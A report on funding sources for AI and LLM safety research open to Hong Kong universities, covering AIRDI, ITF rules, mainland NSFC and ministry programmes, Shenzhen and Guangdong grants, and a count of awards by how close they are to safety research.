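AIRDI is a wholly government-owned company. The legislature's Finance Committee approved HK$1 billion for it in September 2025, and the government appointed its 14-member board in March 2026. It is due to start operating in the second half of 2026. Eight of the directors are professors, including the chairman, Harry Shum. Officials said in June 2026 that, besides working with industry, AIRDI would fund "visionary AI research" at local universities. That could make it a new funder of basic AI research.

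The HK$1 billion has to cover salaries, research, equipment, rent and office costs from 2026–27 to 2030–31. The government's proposal, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Establishment of the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute* (2025), did not break the sum down by category and left the detailed budget to the board. The Digital Policy Office, the department in charge of government technology, approves the allocation each year.

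The staffing plan allows a rough estimate of how much might reach universities. Officials planned for about 50 staff, including a chief executive on more than HK$4 million a year and researchers, a quarter of the total, on more than HK$1.1 million each, according to RTHK's *Legco approves HK$1bn for setting up AI R&D body* (2025). If the other staff were paid as much as the researchers, salaries would come to about HK$58 million a year. Splitting the HK$1 billion evenly over five years gives HK$200 million a year, which leaves about HK$140 million for other spending. If half of that went to universities, the HK$70 million a year would be only about 7% of what the GRF awarded across all subjects in 2026/27, but still a substantial addition for AI groups.

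The government also wants the institute to earn money. Officials hoped it would bring in about HK$300 million by the third year and eventually support itself. Even if that is the total for three years, it equals half the public money the institute would spend over the same period at an even rate. According to RTHK, Tony Wong, the Commissioner for Digital Policy, said the income could come from projects for public administration, patents, consultancy, and perhaps assessments and cybersecurity trials for companies. This target gives the institute a reason to prefer research that someone will pay for soon.

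Its safety tasks are mainly services. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*, a reply to a legislator in March 2026, lists AI standards, safety assessment and consultancy, and a secure environment where companies can train models and test their compliance. It names ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, as one reference for this work. An organisation can manage its AI carefully and still run a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak, so tests against such a standard would not necessarily require research on model behaviour. Kevin Choi, the senior civil servant responsible for technology, told the South China Morning Post that one priority was to fit a locally developed language model into a broader strategy.

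Under the 2025 proposal, an academic committee of leading international scholars would set the institute's directions and topics for upstream research. It would also advise the Innovation and Technology Commission on AI projects across the government's existing schemes. Because this advice would reach the much larger ITF, the committee could have more influence over safety research than the institute's own budget suggests. The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute* lists approving funding initiatives among the board's duties but names no research topics. If the committee chose LLM safety as a topic, universities would have a directed call in that field, which is not on the RGC's list of themes.

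### Do industry conditions work against safety?

Much of this money depends on a company or government department wanting the results, and a jailbreak study has no obvious buyer. If a group at a Hong Kong university found that a type of prompt defeats the safeguards of five leading chatbots, the companies best placed to use the finding would be the developers, mostly in the United States and mainland China, and they could read it free in the published paper. A local bank might be interested, but it cannot retrain another company's model. The group would struggle to name a sponsor that would use the results, a licence it could sell, or a product.

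An example with invented marks and the Commission's weights shows how much this could matter. Suppose the panel gave the jailbreak proposal 25% each for finance, the plan for use and intellectual property, and 80% for every other criterion. Suppose it also gave a more ordinary proposal for a commercial filter 70% for every criterion.

| Proposal | Total as a platform project | Total as a seed project |
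|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak study | 58% | 71% |
| Commercial filter | 70% | 70% |

The jailbreak study loses clearly as a platform project and wins narrowly as a seed project. The industry conditions therefore matter a great deal for platform projects but hardly at all for seed projects, for which a university can receive up to HK$1.4 million without a sponsor.

Other kinds of safety work do have likely buyers. A bank or hospital that runs a chatbot could use a guardrail, a program that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model and blocks what is harmful. A privacy filter, which removes names and account numbers before a question reaches an outside company's model, would appeal to organisations that handle personal data. Companies may also pay to have a model tested before customers use it. The ITF can fund compliance testing, and it counts use by a public body as a success even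 without a commercial market.

The government may be the most promising customer. It plans to bring AI tools into at least 200 administrative procedures by the end of 2027, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's June paper. The departments that use them will need some protection against leaks and manipulation. If a department initiated a project on this, the Commission could waive the sponsorship rule. *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026), another Information Services Department report, describes the 2026 Policy Address's promises to issue guidelines on managing AI agents and encourage the market to assess AI's ethical risks. Guidelines create less demand than a legal requirement to test, but they give companies a reason to ask for help.

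A team building a guardrail also needs a large, varied set of jailbreaks to find out what its filter misses, so a commercial grant can pay for attack research that would have looked unsellable as a separate proposal. But the team might meet a milestone of blocking 95% of a fixed set of attacks within a year while new attacks still get through. A milestone based on attacks that outsiders devise during the project would be harder to meet but a better measure of safety.

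Demand from buyers is weak for research on the risks of future models, as is company support for such research in TRS projects. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, so even a company that took the risk seriously would gain little by funding the research on its own. A sponsor might also prefer not to publish weaknesses in its own system, and it would usually own the results of a collaborative project.

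Competition from other kinds of AI may matter as much as the conditions on sponsorship. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Overview of the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Hong Kong* (2026), government officials said AI had moved on from large language models towards embodied intelligence. Xinhua's *Hong Kong sets up facility to promote industrial use of embodied AI* (2026) reported that a government-backed centre had opened a hub in October to train humanoid robots, and that officials were preparing a HK$10 billion fund to steer private investment into AI and humanoids. If assessors follow these priorities, a guardrail project with a willing sponsor could still score lower on policy fit than a robotics project. Other language model research would face the same disadvantage, including work to make the models more capable.

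## Mainland national programmes open to Hong Kong scholars since 2019

Until 2018, Hong Kong universities could use mainland research money only on the mainland and had to open centres there to receive it, according to the trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook. The central government has since opened some of its programmes to academics who work and spend the money in Hong Kong. Applicants for individual grants choose their own topics, while the larger national programmes set topics in advance. Most of the national calls closest to AI safety are hard to enter from Hong Kong.

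### How the money came to cross the border

From 2010, research bodies that Hong Kong institutions had set up on the mainland could apply for national programmes in their own right. Song, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this and the later steps in *科技计划对港澳地区开放的实践与启示*, a study of how mainland science programmes opened to the two regions, led by staff of the science ministry's evaluation centre. In 2017 the science and finance ministries began a trial of paying laboratories in Hong Kong and Macao directly. According to Instrument Business Outlook, a first RMB22 million went to 16 laboratories and six engineering-centre branches in Hong Kong, an average of RMB1 million each. (The renminbi, or RMB, is the mainland's currency.)

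In May 2018 the two ministries issued rules allowing universities and research institutes in Hong Kong and Macao to lead or join projects under the central government's science programmes. The Shenzhen Finance Bureau later explained that the money could go straight to these institutions. Song and colleagues link the change to instructions that President Xi Jinping gave after scientists in Hong Kong raised the problem. The rules gave only general permission, so each funder still had to open its own schemes.

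The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) began opening programmes to Hong Kong scholars in 2019 with the Excellent Young Scientists Fund, which supports researchers who already have good results in basic research. It reserved 25 awards for Hong Kong and Macao, each worth RMB1.3 million (HK$1.5 million) for up to three years, and eight designated universities could apply, according to HKU (2019). HKU won seven of the 25. Its seven projects ranged from memory during sleep to space physics, and none was about AI.

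The NSFC opened two more grants for individuals over the next five years, and it has since renamed all three as categories of a single Young Scientists Fund. The sums and age limits below are for the 2024 round (HKU, 2024).

| Opened | Name at the time | Name now | Award | Length | Age limit (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Excellent Young Scientists Fund | Category B | RMB2 million | 3 years | Under 38 / under 40 |
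| 2022 | Young Scientists Fund | Category C | RMB300,000 | 3 years | Under 35 / under 40 |
| 2024 | National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars | Category A | RMB4 million (RMB2.8 million in mathematics and management) | 5 years | Under 45 / under 48 |

The NSFC's categories mark career stages and are unrelated to classes A, B and C, which sort grants by how close they are to LLM safety.

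Hong Kong and Macao applicants have had higher approval rates than mainland applicants. Between 2019 and 2023 the NSFC approved 125 of their 968 applications (12.9%) for what is now category B. For 2019 to 2022 the rate was 13.5%, compared with 9.6% on the mainland. In the first year of category C it approved 77 of 194 applications (39.7%), compared with 17.2% on the mainland. Song and colleagues see this as a sign that the region's young researchers are strong. That is probably part of the explanation, but category B applicants competed for reserved places, and category C's first round may have attracted strong candidates who had been waiting for the scheme to open.

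In 2024 the NSFC ended the reserved places, and HKU again won seven category B awards. It also won seven in category A and 21 in category C, and the 35 awards were worth up to RMB48.3 million in total.

### The NSFC's rules for 2026

Researchers apply to the NSFC through a host institution, which is registered with the NSFC and manages the grant. The NSFC's 2026 project guide lists nine host institutions in Hong Kong: the eight publicly funded universities and a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their staff can apply for categories A, B and C. In 2026 the NSFC also opened category B of the innovation groups, a grant for teams, to them for the first time, according to Huanqiu, a mainland news site. The NSFC judges all these applications by the same standard as mainland ones and sets aside no places for Hong Kong.

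The list excludes the General Program, the NSFC's ordinary grant for individual researchers on topics they choose, and its larger grants for key and major projects. A researcher can lead only one project in each category of the Young Scientists Fund, although the holder of a category A award can apply for a renewal. An academic who won one award in each of the three categories at the 2024 rates would receive RMB6.3 million over a career, or about HK$7.3 million at the exchange rate HKU used in 2019. By contrast, a professor can win GRF awards from the RGC repeatedly. The NSFC can therefore help a young professor start a safety group in Hong Kong, but it offers little steady support afterwards.

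The awards also differ greatly in value. At the same exchange rate, category C is worth about HK$350,000, roughly half the average Early Career Scheme award in 2026/27 and enough to pay one researcher at the PhD Fellowship rate for about a year. Category A is worth about HK$4.6 million, or between five and six average GRF awards.

In 2026 the NSFC began to assess male category A applicants under 35 and female ones under 38 separately from older applicants, according to *2026 年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求* (2026), a summary of that year's changes. These younger applicants can also expect support over a longer period. This may help LLM safety, a new field in which many of the people with a strong record are young.

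Several other rules affect who can propose safety research and how:

- **Postdoctoral researchers.** On the mainland they can apply for category C. In Hong Kong they cannot, and they cannot lead a GRF project either, so a postdoctoral researcher in Hong Kong with an idea about jailbreaks needs a professor to propose it.
- **Number of projects.** An academic with a senior title can generally apply for or hold only two NSFC projects at once, counting those in which they are a main participant. The limit follows the person, so a second post at a Shenzhen institute does not raise it.
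- **Type of research.** Applicants must label their project as free exploration, which starts from curiosity, or as goal-oriented basic research, which starts from a national or economic need. For category C the NSFC is testing separate reviews for the two types. A study of why jailbreaks work could plausibly go under either label.
- **Sensitive information.** Applications must contain no classified or sensitive information. Host institutions must set up a security review and hold back any proposal that breaks the rule.

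The rule on sensitive information could cause difficulty for safety researchers. A persuasive jailbreak proposal might include examples of model outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon or content that mainland law forbids. The NSFC does not define "sensitive" in its guide, so the university's reviewers must decide what counts, and they may well be stricter than necessary. An applicant can avoid most of the difficulty by describing the method in general terms and leaving out the examples.

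In its notice on applications and final reports for 2026, the NSFC applies the same ban to progress and final reports, and says it will publish the final reports in full. A group that had found a working attack on a popular chatbot would have to describe it carefully in these reports.

The same notice requires professors to print the grant number on any results, and to name the NSFC first if it was the main funder. They cannot list a paper in the final report unless it carries this credit. They also cannot list papers unrelated to the project, but they have some freedom to decide what is related.

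Other procedures are simpler. Applicants in categories A, B and C do not have to draw up a budget, because the NSFC pays a lump sum and the project leader decides how to spend it under the university's rules. In 2026 they applied between 1 and 20 March for projects starting on 1 January 2027. The wait of more than nine months is as awkward for jailbreak research as the GRF's.

Mainland programmes use different reviewers from the RGC. Song and colleagues explain that mainland funders usually draw reviewers at random from a database of experts, nearly all of them on the mainland, while Hong Kong relies heavily on overseas reviewers. They also argue that Hong Kong researchers are less competitive because they are unfamiliar with the mainland's guides and review rules. Success rates up to 2023 suggest that this unfamiliarity has not hurt them much in the NSFC's competitions, but it may matter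 more in the ministries' programmes, where an application has to match a detailed specification.

### Joint projects with a mainland partner

The NSFC and the RGC also run joint competitions, in which a Hong Kong academic applies together with a mainland one. For 2026 they planned about 50 standard projects, about 10 larger "key" projects and about 10 for young researchers. According to the call for standard projects, NSFC's *2026 年度国家自然科学基金委员会与香港研究资助局联合科研资助基金合作研究项目指南* (2025), the NSFC pays up to RMB1 million per project in direct costs and the RGC gives the Hong Kong side the same level of support. The ceiling for a key project is RMB3 million, according to the NSFC's call for key joint projects (2025). Both types of project last four years, and each side must spend its money in its own jurisdiction.

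A standard project can therefore bring the Hong Kong partner about HK$1.15 million, more than the average GRF award. Applicants choose the subject, but the two funders give priority to six fields, including information science. The proposal has to satisfy two sets of reviewers, because each funder collects its own opinions before the two meet to decide.

The mainland applicant must have a senior title and have led an NSFC project of at least three years. Academics employed in Hong Kong cannot act as the mainland applicant, and staff of a mainland institute founded by a Hong Kong university cannot partner with that university. The NSFC also expects the mainland and Hong Kong applicants to have worked together already.

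A Hong Kong safety group could benefit from the right mainland partner, which may have closer contact with the developers of Chinese language models, while the Hong Kong group may find it easier to test American ones. But sharing data could be difficult. Song and colleagues report that researchers are unsure how mainland data laws apply to scientific data, and that some do not dare to send it across the border. A jailbreak study with artificial prompts should cause few problems, but a study of users' real conversations with a chatbot might need a formal security assessment.

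One of HKU's funded standard projects in information technology aims to make image-generating models run more efficiently by designing algorithms and hardware together, which counts as class C. A safety project would have been equally eligible under the scheme's rules.

The science ministry and the Hong Kong government have a separate arrangement for applied research, the *Agreement on Commencing Jointly Funded Projects between the MOST and HKSAR*, which emphasises four fields: AI, biotechnology, smart cities and financial technology. Each government funds and supervises its own side, and the Hong Kong partner should spend most of its share in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong applicant must meet the Innovation and Technology Commission's eligibility rules. Mainland branches of Hong Kong institutions also cannot apply as the mainland partner under this arrangement.

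### Programmes run by the ministries

The National Key R&D Programme is the science ministry's main set of directed calls, divided into themed programmes that each have their own tasks and targets. Between 2018 and 2021 the government opened 17 of these programmes to Hong Kong and Macao, along with a major project on brain science. In those years Hong Kong universities led 17 projects or sub-projects with RMB138 million in total funding, averaging about RMB8 million each. By the end of 2024, 33 programmes and three major projects were open.

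To apply directly, an organisation must be on a list that the mainland has agreed with Hong Kong and Macao. The list has 20 Hong Kong bodies. Eleven are universities, including three that receive no block grant, and the others include ASTRI and the logistics research centre LSCM. Programme organisers decide for each call whether listed bodies may apply.

Under the NSFC's 2026 call for brain science projects, a listed Hong Kong body can lead or join a project. The leader must be 60 or younger and spend at least six months a year on the work. Leaders and participants at Hong Kong bodies must also follow the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document, and "love the country and love Hong Kong". The NSFC lists no such requirement for its own grants to individuals. The call gives no method for checking compliance, but the requirement may make some academics hesitate to apply.

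Hong Kong universities seem unable to apply to New Generation Artificial Intelligence, the major project closest to LLM research. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), a summary for that university's own staff, Hong Kong scientists can lead a project if a mainland institution employs them. A part-time post is enough, but both employers must supply proof of the post, and the leader must spend six months a year on the project. The summary includes no route for applicants who work only in Hong Kong.

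Some professors have a mainland post or a laboratory in Shenzhen. In August 2026, HKUST's research institute in Futian, Shenzhen, listed a later New Generation AI call and one from the national major project on cyberspace security among its funding opportunities.

### What the calls mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which complicates any search of these calls for LLM safety. The NSFC's 2026 guide, for instance, lists both biosafety and information security as examples of *anquan*. A project on *da moxing anquan* (large-model *anquan*) might therefore concern harmful answers, stolen model weights or both. Lin and colleagues would sort such projects by whether the harm is accidental or deliberate, but Chinese titles often don't show this, so a reader has to look at the project's tasks.

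In 2026 the NSFC invited proposals under a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. Explainability means being able to tell why a model gave a particular answer. It could matter a great deal for safety, since it might help people notice when a model was deceiving its users. The plan responds to three weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind LLMs: models are not robust, are hard to explain and depend heavily on data. The call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), offered about five awards of RMB2 million and about four of RMB3 million to RMB5 million, each for three years.

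The 11 research directions in the call have little to do with preventing harm. Most apply AI to science and engineering, including fusion reactors, aircraft engines and the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. One direction comes close to studying why LLMs behave as they do. Its researchers would investigate how models learn to memorise or to reason, and why training sometimes becomes unstable, using models of at least a billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). But the purpose is to guide training and design a better architecture, and the team must show that its design outperforms the standard one.

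*Anquan* also appears in another direction, on "world models", which predict what will happen next in a physical scene. There it means safe decisions by robots and other agents, such as avoiding a collision. This work could be useful for the safety of AI agents, but it would not involve studying jailbreaks or misuse.

The first 2026 call of the New Generation AI project has a task much closer to LLM safety. In *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the project's office asks for tools that detect and repair errors language models or agents make in scientific work, including false facts, invented references and experiments that nobody could carry out. The task also covers "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with an outside tool that an agent relies on.

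The targets are precise. Within two years, a team must:

- detect at least 90% of invented references;
- find and repair at least ten new types of *anquan* risk automatically, with an accuracy of at least 90%;
- cut the average rate of false statements in its main uses by at least 15% without making the model less capable;
- have its tools in use in three scientific fields.

Tool poisoning clearly falls within LLM safety, and a confident but false answer in medicine or chemistry could do harm. But most of the task is about making AI more reliable for scientists, so it fits class B better than class A. The task is also a small part of the call, accounting for three of the up to 43 projects the office planned. The three teams would compete on the same task.

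The word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), is just as misleading. In the title of this task, the office uses it to mean that a model's answers agree with scientific mechanisms, such as the correct direction of cause and effect. The NSFC's plan uses it in the research direction on tissue samples to mean matching images with written reports. A search for the word in Chinese grant titles would pick up both uses, though neither means alignment in the LLM safety sense.

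Money may be a bigger barrier to the New Generation AI task than eligibility. Applicants must bring at least four times as much as the state contributes, so a project with RMB5 million from the state needs another RMB20 million. Under Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Support Programme, companies need to supply only 10% of the cost of a platform project. A university group would almost certainly need funding from a large company or a local government. As with platform projects, such funding is easier to find for a tool than for a study of model behaviour.

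The table shows which of these programmes were open to academics at publicly funded Hong Kong universities who had no mainland job.

| Programme | Who chooses the topic | Direct entry from Hong Kong | Safety in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC Young Scientists Fund, categories A, B and C | Applicant | Yes | Applicant may propose it |
| NSFC innovation groups, category B | Applicant | Yes, since 2026 | Applicant may propose it |
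| NSFC General Program | Applicant | Not on the list | Applicant may propose it |
| NSFC–RGC joint projects | Applicants | Yes, with a mainland partner | Applicants may propose it |
| NSFC plan on explainable AI | NSFC | Not on the list | Explainability, robustness, safe decisions by robots |
| National Key R&D Programme | Government | Only in calls that admit listed bodies | Depends on the call |
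| Brain science major project | Government | Yes | Conditions on biosafety and information security |
| New Generation AI major project | Government | Apparently not | False statements, invented references, tool poisoning |

The 2018 reform therefore gives Hong Kong safety researchers more chances to propose their own topics than to answer calls for safety research. For a study of jailbreaks, the most realistic options are a category B or C award for a young academic and a joint project for an established one. Neither funder requires company support or a product in these schemes, but under both, safety proposals compete with everything else that young scientists propose, from chemistry to forest ecology.

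## Shenzhen and Guangdong grants, and the institutes that receive them

A Hong Kong university can compete for grants reserved for mainland bodies by registering its own body there, usually a research institute in Shenzhen. The institute is a separate legal entity that employs staff, applies for grants in its own name and spends the money locally. CUHK, CityU, PolyU and HKUST each have a Shenzhen Research Institute, and HKU has the Shenzhen Institute of Research and Innovation. HKUST runs a second institute in Futian, a Shenzhen district bordering Hong Kong. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen is instead a full university with its own professors and students.

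### What an institute can apply for

At the national level, the main benefit of a Shenzhen appointment is access to the NSFC's General Program, which is not open to Hong Kong's own host institutions. Researchers from outside the mainland cannot apply without an appointment there. The NSFC's 2026 application rules let part-time staff of a host institution apply if they state their post, its length and the time they work there each year. A Hong Kong professor with a part-time appointment at a Shenzhen institute can therefore apply, provided the institute is registered as a host.

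Under the NSFC's call for joint projects with the RGC (2025), someone who leads or takes part in a project under mainland status cannot act as the Hong Kong partner until that project ends. A professor may therefore have to choose between a General Program grant through the institute in Shenzhen and a joint grant worth about HK$1.15 million in Hong Kong.

Shenzhen's own natural science fund has stricter rules on who can lead a project. Its general projects are ordinary grants on topics researchers choose. Their leaders must work full-time for an institution in Shenzhen, unless they are doctoral students. A professor whose full-time job is in Hong Kong does not qualify, so the institute needs researchers of its own to lead these projects.

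### One city grant, from application to final check

Shenzhen's 2026 guide to general projects sets out the whole process. For example, a researcher with a doctorate and a full-time contract at an institute might want to study why jailbreaks work on Chinese language models.

1. The researcher joins the city's database of scientists and, if the work raises questions of ethics or information security, obtains approval from an ethics committee. The guide cites national trial rules on the ethics of AI research, and a jailbreak project would probably need this approval.
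2. The institute applies online between 11 May and 10 June. It supplies the researcher's contract, three months of Shenzhen social insurance records and proof of full-time work in the city. The form is in Chinese and English.
3. The city's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau checks the papers, arranges a review and publishes a provisional list for comment. It allows itself 60 working days, not counting certain stages.
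4. The institute signs an agreement and receives the whole award, at most RMB300,000 (about HK$350,000), in one payment.
5. The researcher spends it over three years without an itemised budget. The institute may keep up to 30% of direct costs, excluding equipment, as overhead. On a full award with no equipment, that comes to about RMB69,000.
6. Within six months of the end, the institute applies for a final check against the targets in the original proposal, which the bureau does not normally allow it to change.

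Fixed targets are awkward in jailbreak research because the work becomes outdated quickly. A target such as "explain three families of attack" would stay useful longer than a success rate against a named model.

A Hong Kong professor can join the project through a partner institution, which must receive the smaller share of the money. The first or corresponding author of any resulting paper must be a core member of the team, so a professor who expects to be either has good reason to join formally.

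### The main schemes and their terms

Shenzhen planned up to 1,500 general projects in 2026, more than the RGC's GRF awards for 2026/27, although each is worth less than half the average GRF award. Under the guide to the city's key projects (2026), grants are larger and the city has chosen most of the topics. The key industry R&D plan (2026) is for companies and consortia, and the bureau's *2025年度深圳市自然科学基金计划“深港联合资助A类项目”申请指南* covers joint projects with Hong Kong partners.

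Guangdong's equivalent is the Guangdong Basic and Applied Basic Research Foundation. Under its 2026 guide to general projects, full-time staff of registered host institutions in Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao can apply, so a Hong Kong university registered with the foundation does not need a Shenzhen institute. A notice from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou (2025) lists the amounts of the foundation's larger awards.

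| Scheme | Most per project | Latest known window | Who can lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen general projects | RMB300,000 | 11 May to 10 June 2026 | Full-time staff in Shenzhen, or a doctoral student |
| Shenzhen key projects, first batch | RMB3 million | 1 to 30 June 2026 | Full-time staff in Shenzhen with a senior title |
| Shenzhen–Hong Kong joint projects (Category A) | RMB3 million | 2025 round | A Shenzhen institution with a Hong Kong partner |
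| Shenzhen key industry R&D plan | RMB30 million | 31 August to 9 October 2026 | A Shenzhen company, or a university or institute with one as partner |
| Guangdong general projects | RMB100,000 | Closed 10 June 2026 | Full-time staff of a host institution in Guangdong, Hong Kong or Macao |
| Guangdong distinguished young scholars | RMB1 million | Closed 10 June 2026 | Full-time staff of a host institution |

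The two Guangdong deadlines are for the 2027 round and come from the May 2026 bulletin of HKUST's Futian institute. The sums are from the 2026 round.

Shenzhen also funds young scientists. Under the 2026 guide, awards are worth up to RMB2 million in category A, RMB1 million in category B and RMB300,000 in category C, and a separate strand offers RMB1 million to researchers from overseas. The city planned about 375 awards in total, 200 of them in category C. The category letters are unrelated to those in the Shenzhen–Hong Kong programme.

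The typical Guangdong award is small. The provincial science department's 2025 award list has 3,101 general and distinguished young projects worth RMB400.1 million, which at the standard rates means 3,001 general projects and 100 distinguished ones. A general award of RMB100,000 would pay a researcher at Hong Kong's PhD Fellowship rate for four months. The foundation limits how many applications each institution may make, based on its recent success, and turns away anyone already leading an NSFC project other than a young scientists' award. A professor who wins a General Program grant through a Shenzhen institute therefore cannot apply for a Guangdong general project until that grant ends.

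### Money that may cross the border

Shenzhen funds Hong Kong researchers mainly through the Shenzhen–Hong Kong–Macao science programme. The programme's rules, in force from August 2020, divide it into three categories.

| Category | How it works | Where Shenzhen's money can go | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Partners in both cities apply to their own governments, and each government funds its own side | It stays on the mainland side | The Shenzhen applicant, for the part Shenzhen funds |
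| B | Shenzhen bodies pose technical problems, and Hong Kong or Macao institutions apply to solve them | Shenzhen, Hong Kong or Macao, as the contract allows | The body that posed the problem, or both by agreement |
| C | Hong Kong or Macao institutions propose their own projects | Shenzhen, Hong Kong or Macao, as the contract allows | The Hong Kong or Macao applicant |

Category C is the closest thing to a Shenzhen grant that a Hong Kong laboratory can spend in Hong Kong. The bureau lists all eight publicly funded universities as eligible, and they do not need a Shenzhen institute. According to HKUST's notice, the 2020 call offered up to RMB3 million for two years. That is about HK$3.5 million, more than four times the average GRF award.

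A Shenzhen grant can pay students, postdoctoral researchers and newly hired staff, but not the salaries of existing employees. When the university buys equipment in Hong Kong, the grant covers at most half the price. The city pays 80% of the grant at the start and the rest after an audit. A team that fails its final check must return the whole grant with interest, and its members cannot apply for Shenzhen money for three years. A team that misses its targets after honest work returns only the unspent money. This gives exploratory research some protection, but only if the bureau accepts the team's account of its work.

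The rules allow research on any subject, but any commercial use of the results must take place in Shenzhen. A group that builds a filter for chatbots would have to license or sell it there first, which could cause problems with a sponsor in Hong Kong.

Category C probably no longer operates. GDETO (2023), the Hong Kong government's trade office in Guangdong, announced what seems to have been the latest round, which ran from 3 July to 18 August 2023 and had AI and information security among its priority fields. The programme's five-year rules expired in July 2025 unless the city extended them. Category A has continued within the natural science fund, with up to 20 awards in the 2025 round and "new-generation" AI among its fields. Guangdong runs a similar joint scheme with Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission. Each government pays its own side and funds only projects that both approve,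 according to the provincial science department (2025).

### The Hetao zone

Hetao, also known as the Loop, is a cooperation zone with one park on each side of the border. A joint policy package from the two governments supports research bodies and companies in six fields, one of which is big data and AI. Research bodies in the Shenzhen park and publicly funded Hong Kong universities qualify directly. People hired by a funded team can also apply for the zone's support for skilled staff.

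Shenzhen has gone further in writing rules for its own park. Its draft research support measures favour universities and companies from Hong Kong, Macao and abroad, with AI again among the fields. Applicants would have to do research or business in the park, either as a legal entity or as a branch with some control over its own staff and money. The city would base each year's budget on the previous year's spending. City regulations for the park took effect on 1 March 2026, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

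These incentives mostly reward a university for setting up in the park, whatever it studies. A safety group already planning a Shenzhen laboratory might choose Hetao for the support, but the listed fields don't favor safety research over work on, for example, retail chatbots.

### AI on the topic lists

Shenzhen has asked for research on large-model safety at least once. In its 2024 list of key projects, *2024年度深圳市基础研究专项(自然科学基金)重点项目指南内容*, the city offered up to RMB2 million for a topic whose title translates as "theory of a testing system for safe and trustworthy large AI models". The team would design tests for text, sound, images and video, build databases for the main measures and set up a platform for testing models. Judging by its title, the topic belongs in class A, but the description also mentions general performance tests, so a team could spend much of the money on those.

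The bureau labels each topic with an NSFC discipline code. Eight of the first 36 topics in the computing section had AI codes, including one on large-model safety. Another had the same code, "intelligent systems and AI safety", but was for camouflage paint patterns that stop image-recognition systems from detecting drones. This is an attack on a model, so it belongs to class B. A further topic, without an AI code, was about detecting edits to AI-generated media and protecting copyright.

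The safety topic is missing from the first list of key projects for 2026, which has 56 topics in seven groups. The computing group has 16 topics, covering memory, storage, industrial models, new model designs and scientific simulation. None is about model safety, security, content review or privacy, so the share fell from one in eight to none. The two lists are not quite comparable, because the 2026 list is only a first batch and its computing group is built around a supercomputer.

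The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, appears in the titles of three of the other groups, where it refers to soil and water, city infrastructure and environmental health. In the computing group it appears once, in a description of safer batteries. Two of the computing topics let researchers define their own projects on alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But applicants must show that their design has advantages over existing ones, which leaves little room for a study of misuse.

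Guangdong's list is somewhat more promising. *2027年度广东省基础与应用基础研究（基石）项目支持方向具体内容* lists general intelligence first among eight directions for the province's "cornerstone" basic research projects. One of that direction's four tasks is to build benchmarks for "trustworthy, explainable general intelligence". This task is class B because a team could measure reliability or explainability without ever testing for misuse, but a safety group could make a credible bid.

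The industry R&D plan is less focused on safety. Shenzhen calls the plan's AI field "AI and embodied intelligence" for 2026. The 2025 guide listed "embodied intelligence and edge intelligence", where edge intelligence is AI that runs on devices such as phones and cameras. A university leading a project must have a Shenzhen company as a partner, and the partners together must put in at least as much as the city does.

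### Is a Shenzhen laboratory worth it for a safety group?

Shenzhen and Guangdong grants are probably worth applying for if a professor has several doctoral students and an established institute. The General Program and the city's general projects both let researchers choose their topics, and neither requires a product. Salaries are generally lower in Shenzhen than in Hong Kong, so an award of RMB300,000 pays for more work there. A group in the city is also close to Tencent, one of China's main developers of language models, which might help it get access to models or learn how people attack them.

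The administrative burden is heaviest for small groups. An institute needs its own contracts, payroll, accounts and final reports. For a key project, at least half of the staff must be full-time employees of the lead institution with a year of Shenzhen social insurance, so a laboratory could not win one in its first year. An applicant who builds on an earlier grant from any mainland funder must explain how the new project differs, and the city will not fund the same research twice. For a young professor with two students, running the second laboratory may take more time than the grant saves.

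Universities outside Shenzhen can receive at most 20% of a key project's public money and cannot spend it on equipment. No topic in the 2026 list offers more than RMB2 million, so a Hong Kong partner could get at most RMB400,000, and the computers would stay in Shenzhen. The industry plan has the same 20% limit. Scientific instruments costing RMB500,000 or more also have to go through a city review and be available for others to use.

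Data sharing is a less predictable problem. The uncertainty about mainland data law that Song and colleagues described also affects a single group with laboratories on both sides of the border. If the Shenzhen team collects real conversations with a Chinese chatbot, its colleagues in Hong Kong may not be able to read them, even though the same professor supervises both teams.

Officials know about some of these obstacles. Guangdong's call for policy research, *2027年软科学研究计划面上项目（竞争择优类）申报指南*, invites studies of what blocks the flow of research resources across the border and what holds back joint basic research among Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Easier transfers would help every field, though. To draw Hong Kong groups towards safety, Shenzhen would have to list a topic like the one from 2024 again and let more of the money reach the laboratory that does the work.

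## What the lists of awards show

None of the 159 awards in the lists below clearly belongs in class A (LLM safety). Seventeen belong in class B (trustworthy or secure AI in general), and the other 142 are on different subjects. The count is based on titles, and on abstracts where a university or funder publishes them. It covers only some of the awards Hong Kong's AI groups have won since 2024.

### The count

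The universities' own lists are the most convenient sources for the RGC's open calls, because each groups one department's awards together. HKU's *22 CDS Professors Receive More Than HKD$19.5M Research Funding* lists the 2025/26 awards to its School of Computing and Data Science, which also employs statisticians. Ten older awards on HKU's website are probably from the 2024/25 round, since HKU dates one of them to it. Despite its title, CityU's *Research Impact Fund (RIF) (2025-26)* covers awards to the College of Computing from several funders. CityU's *Congratulations to Five Faculty Members from the Department of Data Science* (2026) adds five awards from the 2026/27 round. PolyU's *Research Projects* lists 15 awards to a data science and AI department over several rounds.

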